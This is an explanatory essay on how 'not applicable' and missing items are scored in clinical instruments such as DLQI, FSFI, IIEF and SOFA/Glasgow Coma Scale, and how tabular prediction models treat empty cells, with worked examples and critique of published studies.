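The retired woman averages 9/8 = 1.125 points per question, so her DLQI-R is 11.25, which is above the cutoff of 10. Rearranging the formula shows that a patient's DLQI-R exceeds 10 whenever her points exceed 10 − *k*, so each "not relevant" answer lowers the number of points she needs by one.

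| "Not relevant" answers | Points needed to pass 10 officially | Points needed to pass 10 on the DLQI-R | Highest possible official score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 11 | 30 |
| 1 | 11 | 10 | 27 |
| 2 | 11 | 9 | 24 |
| 3 | 11 | 8 | 21 |
| 4 | 11 | 7 | 18 |

The official scoring also limits how high these patients can score. Doctors usually read a DLQI of 21 or more as an "extremely large" effect on the patient's life, but someone with four "not relevant" answers cannot reach 21 even by answering "very much" to everything else. Eleven of the Hungarian patients gave four or more such answers.

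The two scorings can also disagree at follow-up about whether a drug has worked. The guidelines count a fall of at least 5 points as an adequate response to treatment. If a patient gives two "not relevant" answers at both visits, a fall of 4 points on the official score is a fall of 5 on the DLQI-R. The official score can also fall because a question no longer applies. If a man scores 12, including 2 points for sport, then stops playing and ticks "not relevant", his official score drops to 10 and he seems to have improved, even if nothing else has changed. His DLQI-R drops only to 11.1.

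### Two readings of the same tick

The argument for the official zero is that the DLQI records what happened in the past week. If a woman plays no sport, her skin did not make sport difficult, so "not at all" is literally true and adding points for sport would count harm that never occurred. In the same way, "no" is literally true of Kaplan's student who never sat the exam.

That argument is convincing for someone who has never cared about sport, but much less so for a man who gave up swimming because people stared at his skin. He may well tick "not relevant" too, since he no longer swims. Nobody can then tell the two people apart from their forms, and his score of zero leaves out one of the worst things the disease has done to him.

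The argument for leaving the item out is that doctors use the total to compare patients, and the sport question provides no information for that comparison when someone plays no sport. Scoring it zero wrongly treats the answer as informative. There is some evidence that the two answers come from different groups. Rencz and colleagues cite an earlier finding that patients who answered "not relevant" had more severe disease than those who answered "not at all", which would be odd if the two answers meant the same thing.

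The DLQI-R score is the average over the questions that apply, multiplied by ten. It may seem to repeat the mistake of the analyst who filled in quality-of-life scores for dead patients, because it puts a number where no value exists, but it can be used without believing that the retired woman has a hidden sport score. The method does assume that the remaining questions fairly represent how much her skin affects her.

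Earlier studies found higher odds of a "not relevant" answer among women, people with less education, people who were single, widowed or divorced, and people who were unemployed or disabled. If the official score of zero for that answer is too low, the scoring is most likely to understate the disease in these groups, and so to keep them below the cut-off for stronger drugs.

### Testing the two scorings on 425 patients

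Rencz and colleagues pooled two surveys from university skin clinics in Hungary. They left out 11 of the 436 patients because of blank answers, and scored the remaining 425 twice, once with "not relevant" as 0 and once with it as missing. They then fitted a Rasch model to each version. This kind of model places patients and questions on a single scale. A patient's position, θ, is how much the disease affects her life, and each step up in the answers to a question has its own position, δ. In the version they used, the partial credit model, the odds of giving answer *k* rather than the one below it follow

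log odds = θ − δ*ₖ*

so a more affected patient is more likely to choose a higher answer on every question. A question misfits if people's answers to it stray too far from what the model predicts. Its answers are out of order if, for instance, there is no stretch of the scale on which "a little" is the likeliest reply.

| | "Not relevant" scored as 0 | "Not relevant" left out |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that misfit on a chi-squared test | Sport, work, sex | None |
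| Questions with answers out of order | Sport, work, sex | Work |
| Reliability (1 is perfect) | 0.910 | 0.914 |
| Questions that men and women answered differently | 6 | 4 |
| Questions that younger and older patients answered differently | 3 | 3 |

The last two rows compare people whom the disease affects equally overall. If a man and a woman with the same θ tend to give different answers about clothes, part of the difference in their totals reflects their sex rather than their disease.

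The three questions with problems were the ones with the most "not relevant" answers, as one would expect if scoring those answers as zero caused the problems. The evidence is strongest for the question about sport, which had highly significant misfit (p < 0.001). A second measure of its fit, on which 1 is ideal, improved from 1.38 to 0.97 when the researchers left out the "not relevant" answers.

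The results for the other two questions are less convincing. The sex question had only narrowly failed the chi-squared test (p = 0.0498), and the work question had failed by slightly more (p = 0.034). Both moved very little on the second measure, where all ten questions were within the usual limits of 0.5 to 1.5 under both scorings. The chi-squared test is also less likely to reveal a misfit when answers are left out, which may partly explain why all three questions passed.

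Reliability was practically the same either way. But reliability measures how consistently the questionnaire separates patients from one another, so it can be high even when all the retired patients score too low. Once the researchers left out the "not relevant" answers, men and women with the same disease burden no longer differed on the question about sex, but younger and older patients did.

The model's results also suggest that the DLQI-R overcorrects slightly. Patients need to be more badly affected before they report trouble with work or sex than before they report itching or embarrassment. If someone skips the work and sex questions, their average comes from questions that are easier to score points on, so it is a little too high. A fairer formula would allow for this, but few clinics would want to fit a Rasch model to decide who gets a drug.

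Rencz and colleagues concluded that "not relevant" should count as missing, and that nobody should directly compare the official scores of patients who gave that answer with those of patients who didn't. The second conclusion is safer, because the data came from two specialist clinics and a Hungarian translation, and Rencz had led the proposal of the DLQI-R.

### More patients over the line

A new scoring method can move patients across a cut-off without being more accurate. In *Validation and application of the Dermatology Life Quality Index score*, Zou, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested a different change on another 425 psoriasis patients, at a hospital in Chengdu. They still scored "not relevant" as zero but added a "moderate" answer to every question, which raised "a lot" to 3 points and "very much" to 4. With this version, 17 more patients (4.0%) met the criteria for severe disease. The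 researchers presented this as a benefit because a low score would no longer delay those patients' treatment.

But the maximum had risen from 30 to 40, while the cut-off had stayed at 10. A patient who answered "a lot" to four questions and "not at all" to the rest would go from 8 points to 12 with no change in her answers. Some of the 17 may well have needed stronger treatment, and the new scores did agree slightly better with another skin questionnaire (a correlation of 0.89, against 0.84 for the old ones). The extra patients still don't show that the new scoring is more accurate, because nearly any scoring that adds points and keeps the same cut-off will classify more patients as having severe disease.

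The same caution applies to the DLQI-R. It can only raise a score or leave it unchanged, so it was bound to put more people above the cutoff. The reason to prefer it is the argument about what "not relevant" means, with some support from the Rasch results.

### When zero means the worst

On the Dermatology Life Quality Index (DLQI), scoring an inapplicable question as zero makes the patient look healthier. On questionnaires about sexual function, where low scores mean worse function, doing so can make the patient look less healthy.

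The Female Sexual Function Index (FSFI), which Raymond Rosen and colleagues published in 2000, has 19 questions about the past four weeks. On 15 of them, 0 means no sexual activity or no attempt at intercourse, while answers that describe an actual experience run from 1 to 5. On the question about how often intercourse hurt, 1 means almost always and 5 means almost never, so a woman who did not attempt intercourse gets a worse score than one who was in pain every time.

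The questionnaire's total score can reach 36, and researchers commonly take 26.55 or less as a sign of dysfunction. A woman whose partner has been abroad all month and who has had no sexual activity can score points on only four questions, two about desire and two about satisfaction. Even if she gives the best possible answer to all four, her weighted total is only 10.

The International Index of Erectile Function (IIEF) also gives 0 for no activity or no attempt on five of the six questions summed for its erectile score. A sexually inactive widower who is fully confident about his erections scores 5 out of 30, in the range for severe dysfunction. Heino Meyer-Bahlburg and Curtis Dolezal criticised the FSFI's zeros in 2007, and Morag Yule, Joyce Davison and Lori Brotto raised the problem with the IIEF in 2011.

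One remedy is to calculate these scores only for people who have been sexually active and to report separately how many have not. This is right for the widower, but some people avoid sex because it hurts or because they expect to fail. They are in the same position as the man who gave up swimming, and leaving them out would remove some of the worst-affected patients from a study.

### One breathing tube and the SOFA score

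In intensive care, the item in dispute is usually the verbal part of the Glasgow Coma Scale. When a patient has a breathing tube, the scale's guidance is to mark this part "not testable" and give no total. However, many other scores require that total as an input, and their formulas cannot accept "not testable" as a value.

One of the most important clinical scales is the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA, which intensive care doctors developed in the 1990s. It gives each of six organ systems 0 to 4 points, where 0 is normal, for a maximum total of 24. Lambden, Laterre and colleagues (2019), in *The SOFA score*, explain how the brain's points depend on the Glasgow Coma Scale total: 15 earns 0 points, 13 or 14 earns 1, 10 to 12 earns 2, 6 to 9 earns 3, and anything lower earns 4.

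The awake patient with a tube scores 4 for her eyes and 6 for movement. If the aid counts her silence as 1, her total is 11 and she gets 2 SOFA points for brain dysfunction. If it counts her speech as normal, her total is 15 and she gets none. Sepsis is defined partly by a rise of 2 or more in the SOFA score, so if she also had an infection, counting her silence as 1 could be enough to meet that threshold.

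The aid should not assume normal speech for every patient with a tube. The next table adds a second such patient, who does not open his eyes or move even in response to pain.

| Treatment of the verbal item | Awake patient's total | SOFA points | Unresponsive patient's total | SOFA points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as 1 | 11 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Count it as 5 | 15 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Replace the whole total with 15 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
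| Mark it "not testable" | None | None | None | None |

Scoring the tube as 1 is badly wrong for the awake patient but probably does little harm for the unresponsive one, who would be unlikely to speak without it. Replacing the total with 15 is reasonable for the awake patient but makes no sense for the unresponsive one, because it discards two scores that the nurse measured. The second and third rows are both ways of "assuming normal", and they give identical results for an alert patient, so the difference is easy to miss until someone checks an unconscious one.

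For intubated patients, some hospitals keep the eye and movement scores and mark the verbal score as missing. The handbook for hospital doctors at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) has them add the two scores and write T after the total, which ranges from 2T to 10T. The awake patient scores 10T, the highest possible with a tube. This works unless a program drops the T, in which case it will treat 10 as an ordinary total and give her 2 SOFA points again.

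Another approach is to estimate the verbal score from the eye and motor scores. *Derived Verbal Score for GCS*, an entry in a software library, refers to a regression for this purpose that Meredith and colleagues published in 1998. Unlike a fixed number, such a formula can give an alert patient a high verbal score and an unresponsive patient a low one. But it still only estimates how the patient would have spoken without the tube.

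### Sedation

Many patients with breathing tubes are also sedated, which is a separate problem. A nurse can test the verbal response of a heavily sedated patient without a tube, and it may truly be "none", so the item applies. But the patient's silence reflects the drug, and the doctors want to know about the brain. *Molecular RNA Correlates of the SOFA Score in Patients with Sepsis*, a study of gene activity, did not correct for sedatives and acknowledged that this artificially lowered the coma scores.

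According to Lambden and colleagues, the brain item is the part of SOFA that clinicians measure least accurately. The score's developers entered an assumed value for sedated patients, and the recorded values varied a good deal. Lambden and colleagues proposed a rule for clinical trials, so that every hospital would do the same:

1. While the patient is receiving sedatives, use the last coma score from before the tube went in.
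2. If there is no such score, use 15.
3. Start testing again from 24 hours after the sedative infusion stops, if the clinician at the bedside is satisfied that the drug has worn off.

The first step uses a real measurement of the same patient, but that measurement gets older every day. If a patient arrives with a score of 14, spends six days under sedation and has a stroke on the third, the record will show 14 throughout. The second step is a pure assumption. If an ambulance crew finds a man unconscious and intubates him at the roadside without writing down a score, he enters the trial with his brain function recorded as normal.

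The rule applies only while patients receive sedatives, so it leaves out awake, unsedated patients with a breathing tube, whose speech can't be tested either.

### What SOFA-2 changed

*Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (Ranzani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes the first update of the SOFA score in almost 30 years. To produce it, an international group combined the views of a 60-member expert panel with records from 3.3 million intensive care admissions in nine countries.

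The new brain item still uses the coma total, but each level now has an alternative that does not require speech, so nobody has to invent a verbal response for a patient who cannot speak. A patient gets 0 points for a total of 15, or for a thumbs-up, a fist or a peace sign. Reaching towards the source of pain scores 1, only pulling away from it scores 2, and not responding to it scores 4. The awake patient with the tube can give a thumbs-up, so she scores 0, and the unresponsive man scores 4.

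This seems the best of these solutions because it replaces an item that does not apply with one that does. Its drawback is that a thumbs-up shows that she can follow a command but not that she knows what year it is. As a result, a confused patient with a tube may get 0 points, while an equally confused patient without one has a total of 14 and gets 1 point. Lobo, Roepke and colleagues (2025), in *Using the SOFA 2.0 score*, note that the revision also has specific criteria for sedated patients and counts drug treatment for delirium as a sign of brain dysfunction, which may catch some of these cases.

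The group took a similar approach to the kidneys. The original score depends on urine output and on creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Dialysis removes creatinine, so a patient whose kidneys have stopped working can still have a good creatinine result. The value is present and accurate, but it reflects the dialysis more than the kidneys. SOFA-2 therefore takes dialysis into account.

### The same chart entry, scored two ways

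Researchers who study old records cannot examine the patients, so they rely on what nurses wrote. Many use MIMIC, a family of anonymised databases from a Boston teaching hospital. In its coma charts, nurses could record the verbal item as "No Response-ETT" (endotracheal tube), which distinguishes intubated patients from others who gave no verbal response. Converting these entries to numbers can erase that distinction.

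MIT's Laboratory for Computational Physiology, which maintains MIMIC, shares code for calculating common scores. Its script for the lowest coma total on a patient's first day in MIMIC-III, an older version of the database, works roughly like this:

1. It converts the entry for a tube to 0, a number that the coma scale does not use.
2. Wherever it finds that 0, it sets the total to 15, whatever the eye and movement scores are. It does the same if the verbal entry is blank and the previous one, up to six hours earlier, recorded a tube.
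3. In other cases it adds the three parts. It fills most blanks from the previous six hours, or with the normal score if there is nothing to copy.
4. It keeps the lowest total from the first 24 hours.

In a comment, the programmers explain that 15 is for sedated patients, in line with SAPS II, an older severity score. But the developers of SAPS II used the patient's actual score from before sedation, which they got from the medical record or the doctor who had ordered the drugs. The script doesn't check for sedatives, only for the tube. If a patient had a low score earlier that day, before the tube went in, the fourth step will keep it. But if a patient arrived unconscious with the tube already in place and kept it all day, his lowest total is 15, the same as a fully alert patient's.

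The script records the tube in a separate column, so a careful user can find these patients and handle them differently. Anyone who uses only the total will not know that some patients had a tube.

Researchers who reuse shared code also adopt such choices. *SAPS-II and Sepsis-3 on vanilla PostgreSQL MIMIC-III v1.3*, a public collection of scripts, copies the laboratory's SAPS II code word for word. In *Early prediction of mortality upon intensive care unit admission*, Yeh, Kuo and colleagues (2024) used the laboratory's code for the newer MIMIC-IV to prepare data for models that predict deaths. The coma score was among the models' important inputs.

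In *Early pharmacologic venous thromboembolism prophylaxis and in-hospital mortality in ICU patients*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied whether 2,380 MIMIC-IV patients with bleeding in the brain were less likely to die if they received drugs against blood clots within 48 hours. They instead counted "No Response-ETT" as 1, which they call the standard convention for MIMIC-IV. This affected 34% of the complete coma assessments. For an awake patient with a breathing tube, the same chart entry gives a total of 11 in this study and 15 in the older script.

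Chen and colleagues stated that the 1 does not reflect a testable response, flagged every case, and repeated the analysis with only the movement score, which a tube does not affect. Patients who received the drugs early died at 0.65 times the rate of the others in the original analysis and at 0.64 times the rate in the repeat. The coma score was one of 17 characteristics that the researchers used to make the two groups comparable, so errors in individual scores probably had limited influence. Such errors would matter more if a doctor used the same scores to judge one patient.

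Papers based on other hospitals' records vary just as much. Palmowski, Nowak and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing SOFA score trajectories in sepsis using machine learning*, followed the rule proposed by Lambden and colleagues, including a score of 15 for patients with no earlier score. *Comparative performance of APACHE II, SOFA, and Charlson Comorbidity Index*, a study of deaths from sepsis, did the same. In *SOFA in sepsis*, trained nurses made a best guess for sedated patients. *Observational study of missing SOFA score data frequency in RCTs* reports that other researchers drop the brain item, which leaves a score out of 20. Dropping it avoids a false entry but also discards the eye and movement scores, and a reader may mistake 8 out of 20 for 8 out of 24.

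A short note next to the number would let later readers undo most of these choices. The ambulance standard NEMSIS has a list of such notes for coma scores. One of them, LOINC code *LA17102-7*, means that the score has "legitimate values without interventions such as intubation and sedation".

### Scores for patients who have died

Truncation by death also affects SOFA, because trials often measure how the score changes over several days. Lambden and colleagues describe CITRIS-ALI, a trial of vitamin C for patients with sepsis and lung injury. Fewer patients died in the vitamin C group, but the main outcome, the change in a version of the SOFA score, showed no apparent benefit. The analysis left out patients who died, so deaths among the sickest patients on placebo could have hidden a treatment effect.

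Lambden and colleagues list three alternatives for scoring patients who die: keep the last score, assign the maximum score, or add a further penalty for death. They found no consensus on which to use. Palmowski and colleagues kept the last score both for patients who died and for those who left intensive care. Under that rule, a patient who dies on the third day with a score of 9 has the same scores for the rest of the week as one who stays alive and remains at 9.

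### Agreement and prediction

Rescoring shows how much a total depends on the scoring convention and whose total rises or falls when that convention changes. It cannot show which total is correct, so researchers usually use one of two other tests.

One is agreement with experts. In *Automated Calculation of Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score*, Helleberg, Sundelin and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that treats coma scores under sedation as not assessable and carries forward the last earlier one. Its agreement with specialists' scoring of 300 patient-days was 0.99 for the whole score, where 1 is perfect, and 0.95 for the brain item, the lowest of the six items. This is good evidence that the program works as intended. But the specialists were following the same published rule, so they and the program would both give an outdated 14 to the patient who has a stroke under sedation.

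The other test is how well a score predicts death, usually measured by the AUROC, the chance that a patient who died has a higher score than one who survived. *Current Utility of Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score*, a review, cites a study in which researchers replaced the coma scale with the Richmond Agitation-Sedation Scale, which staff can use in ventilated patients. The modified score had an AUROC of 0.814, against 0.799 for the usual SOFA score, which is a good reason to use the replacement for predicting deaths.

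Better predictions are only weak evidence that one score describes patients more truthfully than another. Patients with breathing tubes tend to be sicker than those without, so an aid that gives every patient with a tube a verbal score of 1 may predict better because the score now reflects who has a tube, even though the entry is false. In Helleberg, Sundelin and colleagues' *Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score* (2026), assuming that missing results were normal gave better predictions than estimating them statistically, but this is also weak evidence that the results were normal.

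Asking the patient is often a better way to find out. A nurse can ask an awake patient who cannot speak to write down the date, which tests whether she is orientated without scoring her as if she had spoken. A dermatologist can ask anyone who ticks "not relevant" for sport whether their skin is the reason. The answer would distinguish someone who gave up swimming because of their skin from someone who never played sport. Rescoring the old forms cannot recover that information.

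## Experiments with predictive models on tables

A clinical score usually comes with a convention for items that do not apply, even if hospitals disagree about which one to use. A predictive model learns from a table of past cases, and its builder must decide what to give it when a cell is empty. Researchers have compared many options, but mostly by how well the model predicts, and mostly on data where the empty cells stand for real values that were not recorded.

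### Six treatments of an empty cell

Suppose a bank has never called Ana, and it called Ben last spring but lost the record. In the bank's table, the column for days since the last contact is empty for both, although a correct value exists only for Ben.

| Treatment | What the model receives | What this implies about Ana and Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Zero filling | 0 for both | The bank called both today |
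| Filling with a normal or average value | 180 for both | The bank called both about six months ago |
| Imputation from other columns | An estimate for each, such as 150 and 210 | The bank called each on some plausible date |
| Missing-value indicator | A filler number and a flag set to 1 for both | Both cells are empty |
| Default branch in a decision tree | No number; both go the same way at any question about days | Both belong with whichever customers went that way |
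| Learned "missing" embedding | The same list of numbers for both | Both cells are empty |

None of these treatments alone distinguishes a value that does not exist from one that nobody recorded. Imputation may fill in different numbers for Ana and Ben, but it still gives Ana a date for a call that never took place.

The missing-value indicator is less misleading, since it marks only that the cell is empty, but it has the same value for both groups. Suppose 9% of 900 customers the bank never called would open an account, and 25% of 100 customers whose records it lost. A model that has only this indicator will estimate 10.6% for all 1,000. That estimate is close to the true rate for customers like Ana, whom the bank never called, but less than half the true rate for those like Ben, whose records it lost.

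Other columns can show why a value is missing. In the Portuguese bank's data, the previous campaign's outcome can be "nonexistent", and a model can learn to treat customers with that entry differently. If no column gives the reason, the model cannot recover it.

Decision trees sort cases with a series of yes/no questions, such as whether the last call was within 30 days, so they need a rule for cases with no answer. *Trinary Decision Trees for handling missing data* (2023) describes the majority rule, which sends empty cells down the branch that received the most training cases. *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (2019) compares several alternatives. A tree can use another column that usually gives the same split, or send a fraction of the case down each branch. It can also try sending empty cells left, sending them right, or splitting on whether the cell is empty,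 and keep whichever works best. Splitting on whether the cell is empty separates empty cells from full ones, but still sends Ana and Ben down the same branch.

Trees can help here because they use a column only on some paths. If a tree checks whether the bank has ever called a customer, and checks the number of days only when the answer is yes, it never needs a number for Ana. It has in effect learned a skip rule. *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025) introduces training methods that discourage trees and other models from relying on empty cells. But penalizing every empty cell could also make a tree avoid a useful blood test that staff often forget to record.

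Neural networks turn each cell into an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts, and many learn an extra embedding for "missing". *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that still does this and ranks first on eight benchmarks of prediction from tables. The model fills each gap with an estimate and adds a learned embedding to mark the cell as missing.

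The model's developers trained it on artificial tables, generating all the values first and then removing some. They imitated several causes of missing data, including failed sources, laboratory values that staff record only for patients with a certain diagnosis, and instruments that cannot report values outside their range. The training data therefore contained no gaps where a value had never existed.

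### Filling gaps without breaking skip rules

Imputation does not have to invent a call for Ana. Leng and colleagues point to survey research by Zhang and others (2024) that uses known rules about which questions apply to preserve skip patterns while filling gaps. For a survey that asks parents about their children's school, a procedure of this kind could work as follows:

1. If the respondent said she has no children, mark the school question "not applicable" and leave it alone.
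2. If she has children but did not answer the school question, estimate her answer from those of other parents.
3. If she also left out whether she has children, estimate that first, and estimate an answer about the school only if the result is "yes".

Statisticians often make several copies of a table, each with the missing values filled in differently, to reflect their uncertainty. Suppose a woman left blank both whether she has children and how satisfied she is with their school. She may have children, and therefore a satisfaction rating, in only some of the copies, which is reasonable because nobody knows whether the school question applies to her. A program that fills the two columns separately can give her a satisfaction rating in a copy where she has no children.

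### A robot without a jacket

A model can still make errors when "not applicable" has its own code if it treats that code like any other value. *Reasoning with Missing, Not-applicable and Irrelevant Meta-values in Concept Learning* (Michalski and Wojtusiak, 2005) illustrates this with a rule that a robot is friendly if its jacket is not red. One robot has no jacket, so its jacket colour is "not applicable". If the program treats that entry as a colour, it classifies the robot as friendly because the entry is not "red".

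Their program, AQ21, learns rules from tables and applies the condition only to robots with jackets. To do this, it encodes colour as a string of zeros and ones, with one position each for red, green and blue, in that order, and a final position for a missing value.

| Entry or condition | Code |
|---|---|
| Green | 0100 |
| Missing | 0001 |
| Irrelevant | 1110 |
| Not applicable | 0000 |
| Condition: "not red" | 0110 |

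An entry meets a condition if both have a 1 in the same position. "Not applicable" has no 1s, so it cannot meet any condition, whether positive or negative. "Irrelevant" stands for every colour at once, so it meets every condition. A missing colour may or may not meet a condition, so AQ21 uses a separate procedure that can estimate the chance of a match from similar cases or report which value someone needs to find.

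This design is better than an extra category, but Michalski and Wojtusiak's accuracy comparisons on data about volcanoes, countries and computer users tested only the handling of missing values, not how much the code for "not applicable" improves predictions.

### Measuring each case by the features it has

Chechik, Heitz and colleagues (2008) measured this kind of benefit in *Max-margin Classification of Data with Absent Features*. They wanted a classifier that could handle cases lacking some features altogether, such as a hatchback with no separate boot, without filling in values for parts that do not exist.

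They started from the support vector machine, a method that draws a boundary between two groups. It gives each feature a weight and scores a case by multiplying each value by its weight and adding up the results. The sign of the score determines the group. A case's *margin* is its distance from the boundary on the correct side:

margin = *y*(*w* · *x*) / ‖*w*‖

Here *x* is the list of the case's values, *w* is the list of weights, and *y* is +1 or −1 depending on the case's group. ‖*w*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Training adjusts the weights to make the smallest margin as large as possible.

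Replacing a nonexistent feature with zero seems harmless, because it adds nothing to the score. But the feature's weight still counts in ‖*w*‖, so the case looks closer to the boundary than it should. Chechik and colleagues use only the weights of the features that case *i* has, which they write as *w*⁽ⁱ⁾:

ρᵢ(*w*) = *y*ᵢ(*w*⁽ⁱ⁾ · *x*ᵢ) / ‖*w*⁽ⁱ⁾‖

Suppose two features have weights 3 and 4, so ‖*w*‖ is 5. A case in the positive group has a value of 2 for the first feature and lacks the second, so its score is 3 × 2 = 6. Its margin is 6/5 = 1.2 with zero filling and 6/3 = 2 with the new formula.

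On a graph, the boundary is the line 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ = 0. Zero filling puts the case at (2, 0), and the nearest point on the line is (1.28, −0.96). Reaching that point would require changing the second feature from 0 to −0.96, but the case has no second feature. Only its first feature can change, and along that axis the boundary is 2 units away.

If we add a complete case at (0.5, 1.5), its margin is 7.5/5 = 1.5. With zero filling, the incomplete case seems closer to the boundary, so training will shift the boundary away from it. By the new measure, the complete case is closer, so training should shift the boundary away from that case instead. Zero filling doesn't change which side of a given boundary a case falls on, but it can lead training to choose the wrong boundary.

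The new margins are harder to maximise because each case has its own denominator. Chechik and colleagues fitted an ordinary support vector machine, rescaled each case's margin by ‖*w*⁽ⁱ⁾‖/‖*w*‖ (0.6 in the example), and fitted it again. The process does not always converge, but they got the best results after two to five rounds.

They compared the method with filling by zero, by the average, by similar cases and by a statistical model, and with missing-value indicators. The results depended on why the values were missing:

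- **Values deleted at random.** They removed 90% of the values from six standard data sets. There was a clear winner on only one, where the new method was right 90% of the time and indicators, the next best, 84%.
- **Cars in photographs.** The features described up to ten possible matches for each of 19 landmarks on a car, such as the front windscreen. The new method made significantly fewer errors than all the others.
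- **Enzymes in yeast.** The task was to tell whether an enzyme belonged at a given place in a network of chemical reactions. Some features compared it with neighbours of a particular type, and did not exist if it had no such neighbour. The new method again did significantly better than the alternatives.

If anything, the comparison favored two of the rival methods, filling in values from similar cases and filling them in with the statistical model. For both, Chechik and colleagues reported whichever of several settings did best on the test data.

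The yeast result is the better evidence about inapplicable items. In the photographs, a feature could be missing because the car lacked the part or because the software had failed to find a good match for it, and only the first is inapplicability. Chechik and colleagues also found that indicators often did well, because a model can use information about which values are missing. Their own method does not use that information. It also skips inapplicable and lost values in the same way, so someone has to identify the inapplicable features.

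A column of categories can take "not applicable" as one more category, but a column of numbers has no natural place for it. In *Missing or Inapplicable*, Liu, Comar and colleagues (2013) developed decision trees and kernel classifiers for numerical features that do not apply to every case. Kernel classifiers compare cases by how similar they are.

### Separate codes in NANO

NANO, the method that Leng and colleagues developed, gives a neural network different inputs for the two kinds of gap. An unobserved value can come with an estimate and a confidence α between 0 and 1. The network then receives a blend:

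input = α × (embedding of the estimate) + (1 − α) × (embedding for "not observed")

With α = 1 the estimate counts as a trusted measurement. With α = 0 it has no effect, so every wild guess gives the same input as an empty cell. For numerical columns, the recommended confidence is

α = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where τ is how much the true values vary and σ is the typical error of the estimate. Suppose patients' weights vary by about 20 kg and a nurse can judge them by eye to within about 10 kg. Then α = 400/(400 + 100) = 0.8. For a guess that is typically 40 kg out, α is only 0.2. (Strictly, NANO's formula measures both quantities on the scale of the embeddings, but the arithmetic is the same.)

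When Leng and colleagues gave their networks estimates of mixed quality and labelled them all as fully trusted, the typical numerical error was more than double what it was with correct confidence labels. Filling gaps with zeros or normal values also presents a guess as a measurement. But these networks had learned to rely on the labels, so the damage would probably be smaller in a model trained on unlabelled fillers.

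No value of α can express that an item does not apply, because even α = 0 assumes that a value exists. NANO therefore has a separate embedding for each column's "not applicable" state, to which it can add the reason:

input = *b* + *W r*

Here *b* is the learned embedding for "not applicable" in that column, *r* is the average embedding of the columns that explain why it doesn't apply, and *W* is a learned matrix that converts *r* into a form suited to the column. For Ana, the reason column could be the number of earlier calls, which is 0. If that column is empty or hidden, *r* is 0 and the network receives *b* alone. Someone has to list the reason columns only once per table, not for every customer.

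Leng and colleagues could verify too few inapplicable cases in their natural benchmark data to test this properly, so they added artificial columns to three data sets, about online shoppers, soil and diabetes patients. This made between 14.0% and 16.6% of all cells inapplicable. They hid 30% of the known values and measured how well nine network designs recovered them, running each design five times. The table gives the average error and, after the ±, the standard deviation across designs and runs. Numerical errors are in units of each column's standard deviation.

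| Data set | One code for both kinds of gap | Separate "not applicable" code | Separate code with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Numerical error* | | | |
| Online shoppers | 0.682 ± 0.081 | 0.671 ± 0.079 | 0.670 ± 0.078 |
| Soil | 0.442 ± 0.068 | 0.440 ± 0.073 | 0.438 ± 0.069 |
| Diabetes | 0.434 ± 0.042 | 0.419 ± 0.043 | 0.421 ± 0.048 |
| *Wrong categories (%)* | | | |
| Online shoppers | 25.77 ± 4.27 | 25.82 ± 4.84 | 25.74 ± 4.73 |
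| Soil | 19.91 ± 1.90 | 19.03 ± 2.01 | 18.97 ± 2.16 |
| Diabetes | 15.00 ± 2.09 | 14.64 ± 1.83 | 14.59 ± 1.77 |

The separate code had a lower error than the single code in five of the six comparisons, and in all six when reasons were added. But the gains were small. The largest numerical gain was 0.015, on the diabetes data, where the standard deviations were above 0.04. The separate code reduced wrong categories by at most 0.9 percentage points, with standard deviations of about 2.

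This overlap does not show that the gains are due to chance. The standard deviations combine nine network designs, some much better than others, so the ranges could overlap even if a code helped every design slightly. A comparison within each design would be more informative. Leng and colleagues also dropped the worst of the five runs for each design and measure. They did this for all three treatments, but it still makes the results look steadier than they were.

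Leng and colleagues suggest that the gains were modest because inapplicable cells were a small share of the data. Another likely explanation is that the networks could often infer which items applied, because exact rules based on other columns determined where the artificial gaps fell, and many of those columns were still visible.

Some of the artificial gaps also hide values that exist. A shopper who opened no information pages has no average time per information page, so that item does not apply. In the diabetes data, however, one added column gives the number of medications, in bands, only for patients with at least eight diagnoses or with earlier outpatient or emergency visits. The other patients have a number of medications too, but the researchers left it out. Leng and colleagues call such rules "reporting scopes". These rules are useful for testing whether a network can use a known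 reason for a gap.

### Filling gaps in hospital records

Studies of hospital data have compared the usual ways of handling missing values on a larger scale. *Incorporating informatively collected laboratory data from EHR in clinical prediction models* (Sun, Engelhard and colleagues, 2024) used records of 105,198 stays at Duke University Hospital from 2014 to 2016. Its models predicted every 12 hours whether a patient would die on the ward or move to intensive care in the next 12. The inputs included 12 laboratory tests. Five were routine and were missing about half the time. The other seven, which doctors ordered only when they saw a need, were missing about 90% of the time.

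Normal-value filling replaced each missing result with the middle of the healthy range, such as 1.35 for lactate, whose range was 0.5 to 2.2. Other methods used the average, an estimate from the patient's other results, or a learned embedding. Another sorted each test into "low", "normal", "high" or "unknown". The experiments also tested carrying the last result forward where there was one.

The best way to handle missing results depended on the model. Carrying the last result forward and filling any remaining gaps with normal values worked best for two models that used data from one 12-hour period at a time. The learned embedding or the "unknown" category worked best for a network that used the patient's data over time, and carrying results forward tended to make its predictions worse. Estimating results from the patient's other data gave the worst predictions with all three models, possibly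 because the estimates came from patients whose doctors had ordered the test, who were sicker on average.

The network designs in this study are now dated, but the reasoning behind filling in missing values with normal ones still applies. If doctors order a lactate test only when they are worried, an untested patient's lactate is usually normal. But filling in a normal value makes no sense for the best verbal response of a patient who can't speak because of a breathing tube.

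Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data*, ran a more controlled comparison with records of 886 children in intensive care in San Francisco. It had four steps:

1. They divided each child's time on a breathing tube into four-hour periods, with 99 variables for each. About 18% of the cells were empty.
2. They filled every gap, mostly by drawing a straight line between the measurements before and after it or copying the nearest one. This gave them a complete table to treat as the truth.
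3. They deleted values in 300 different versions of the table, varying how many they removed and whether the deletions depended on the values.
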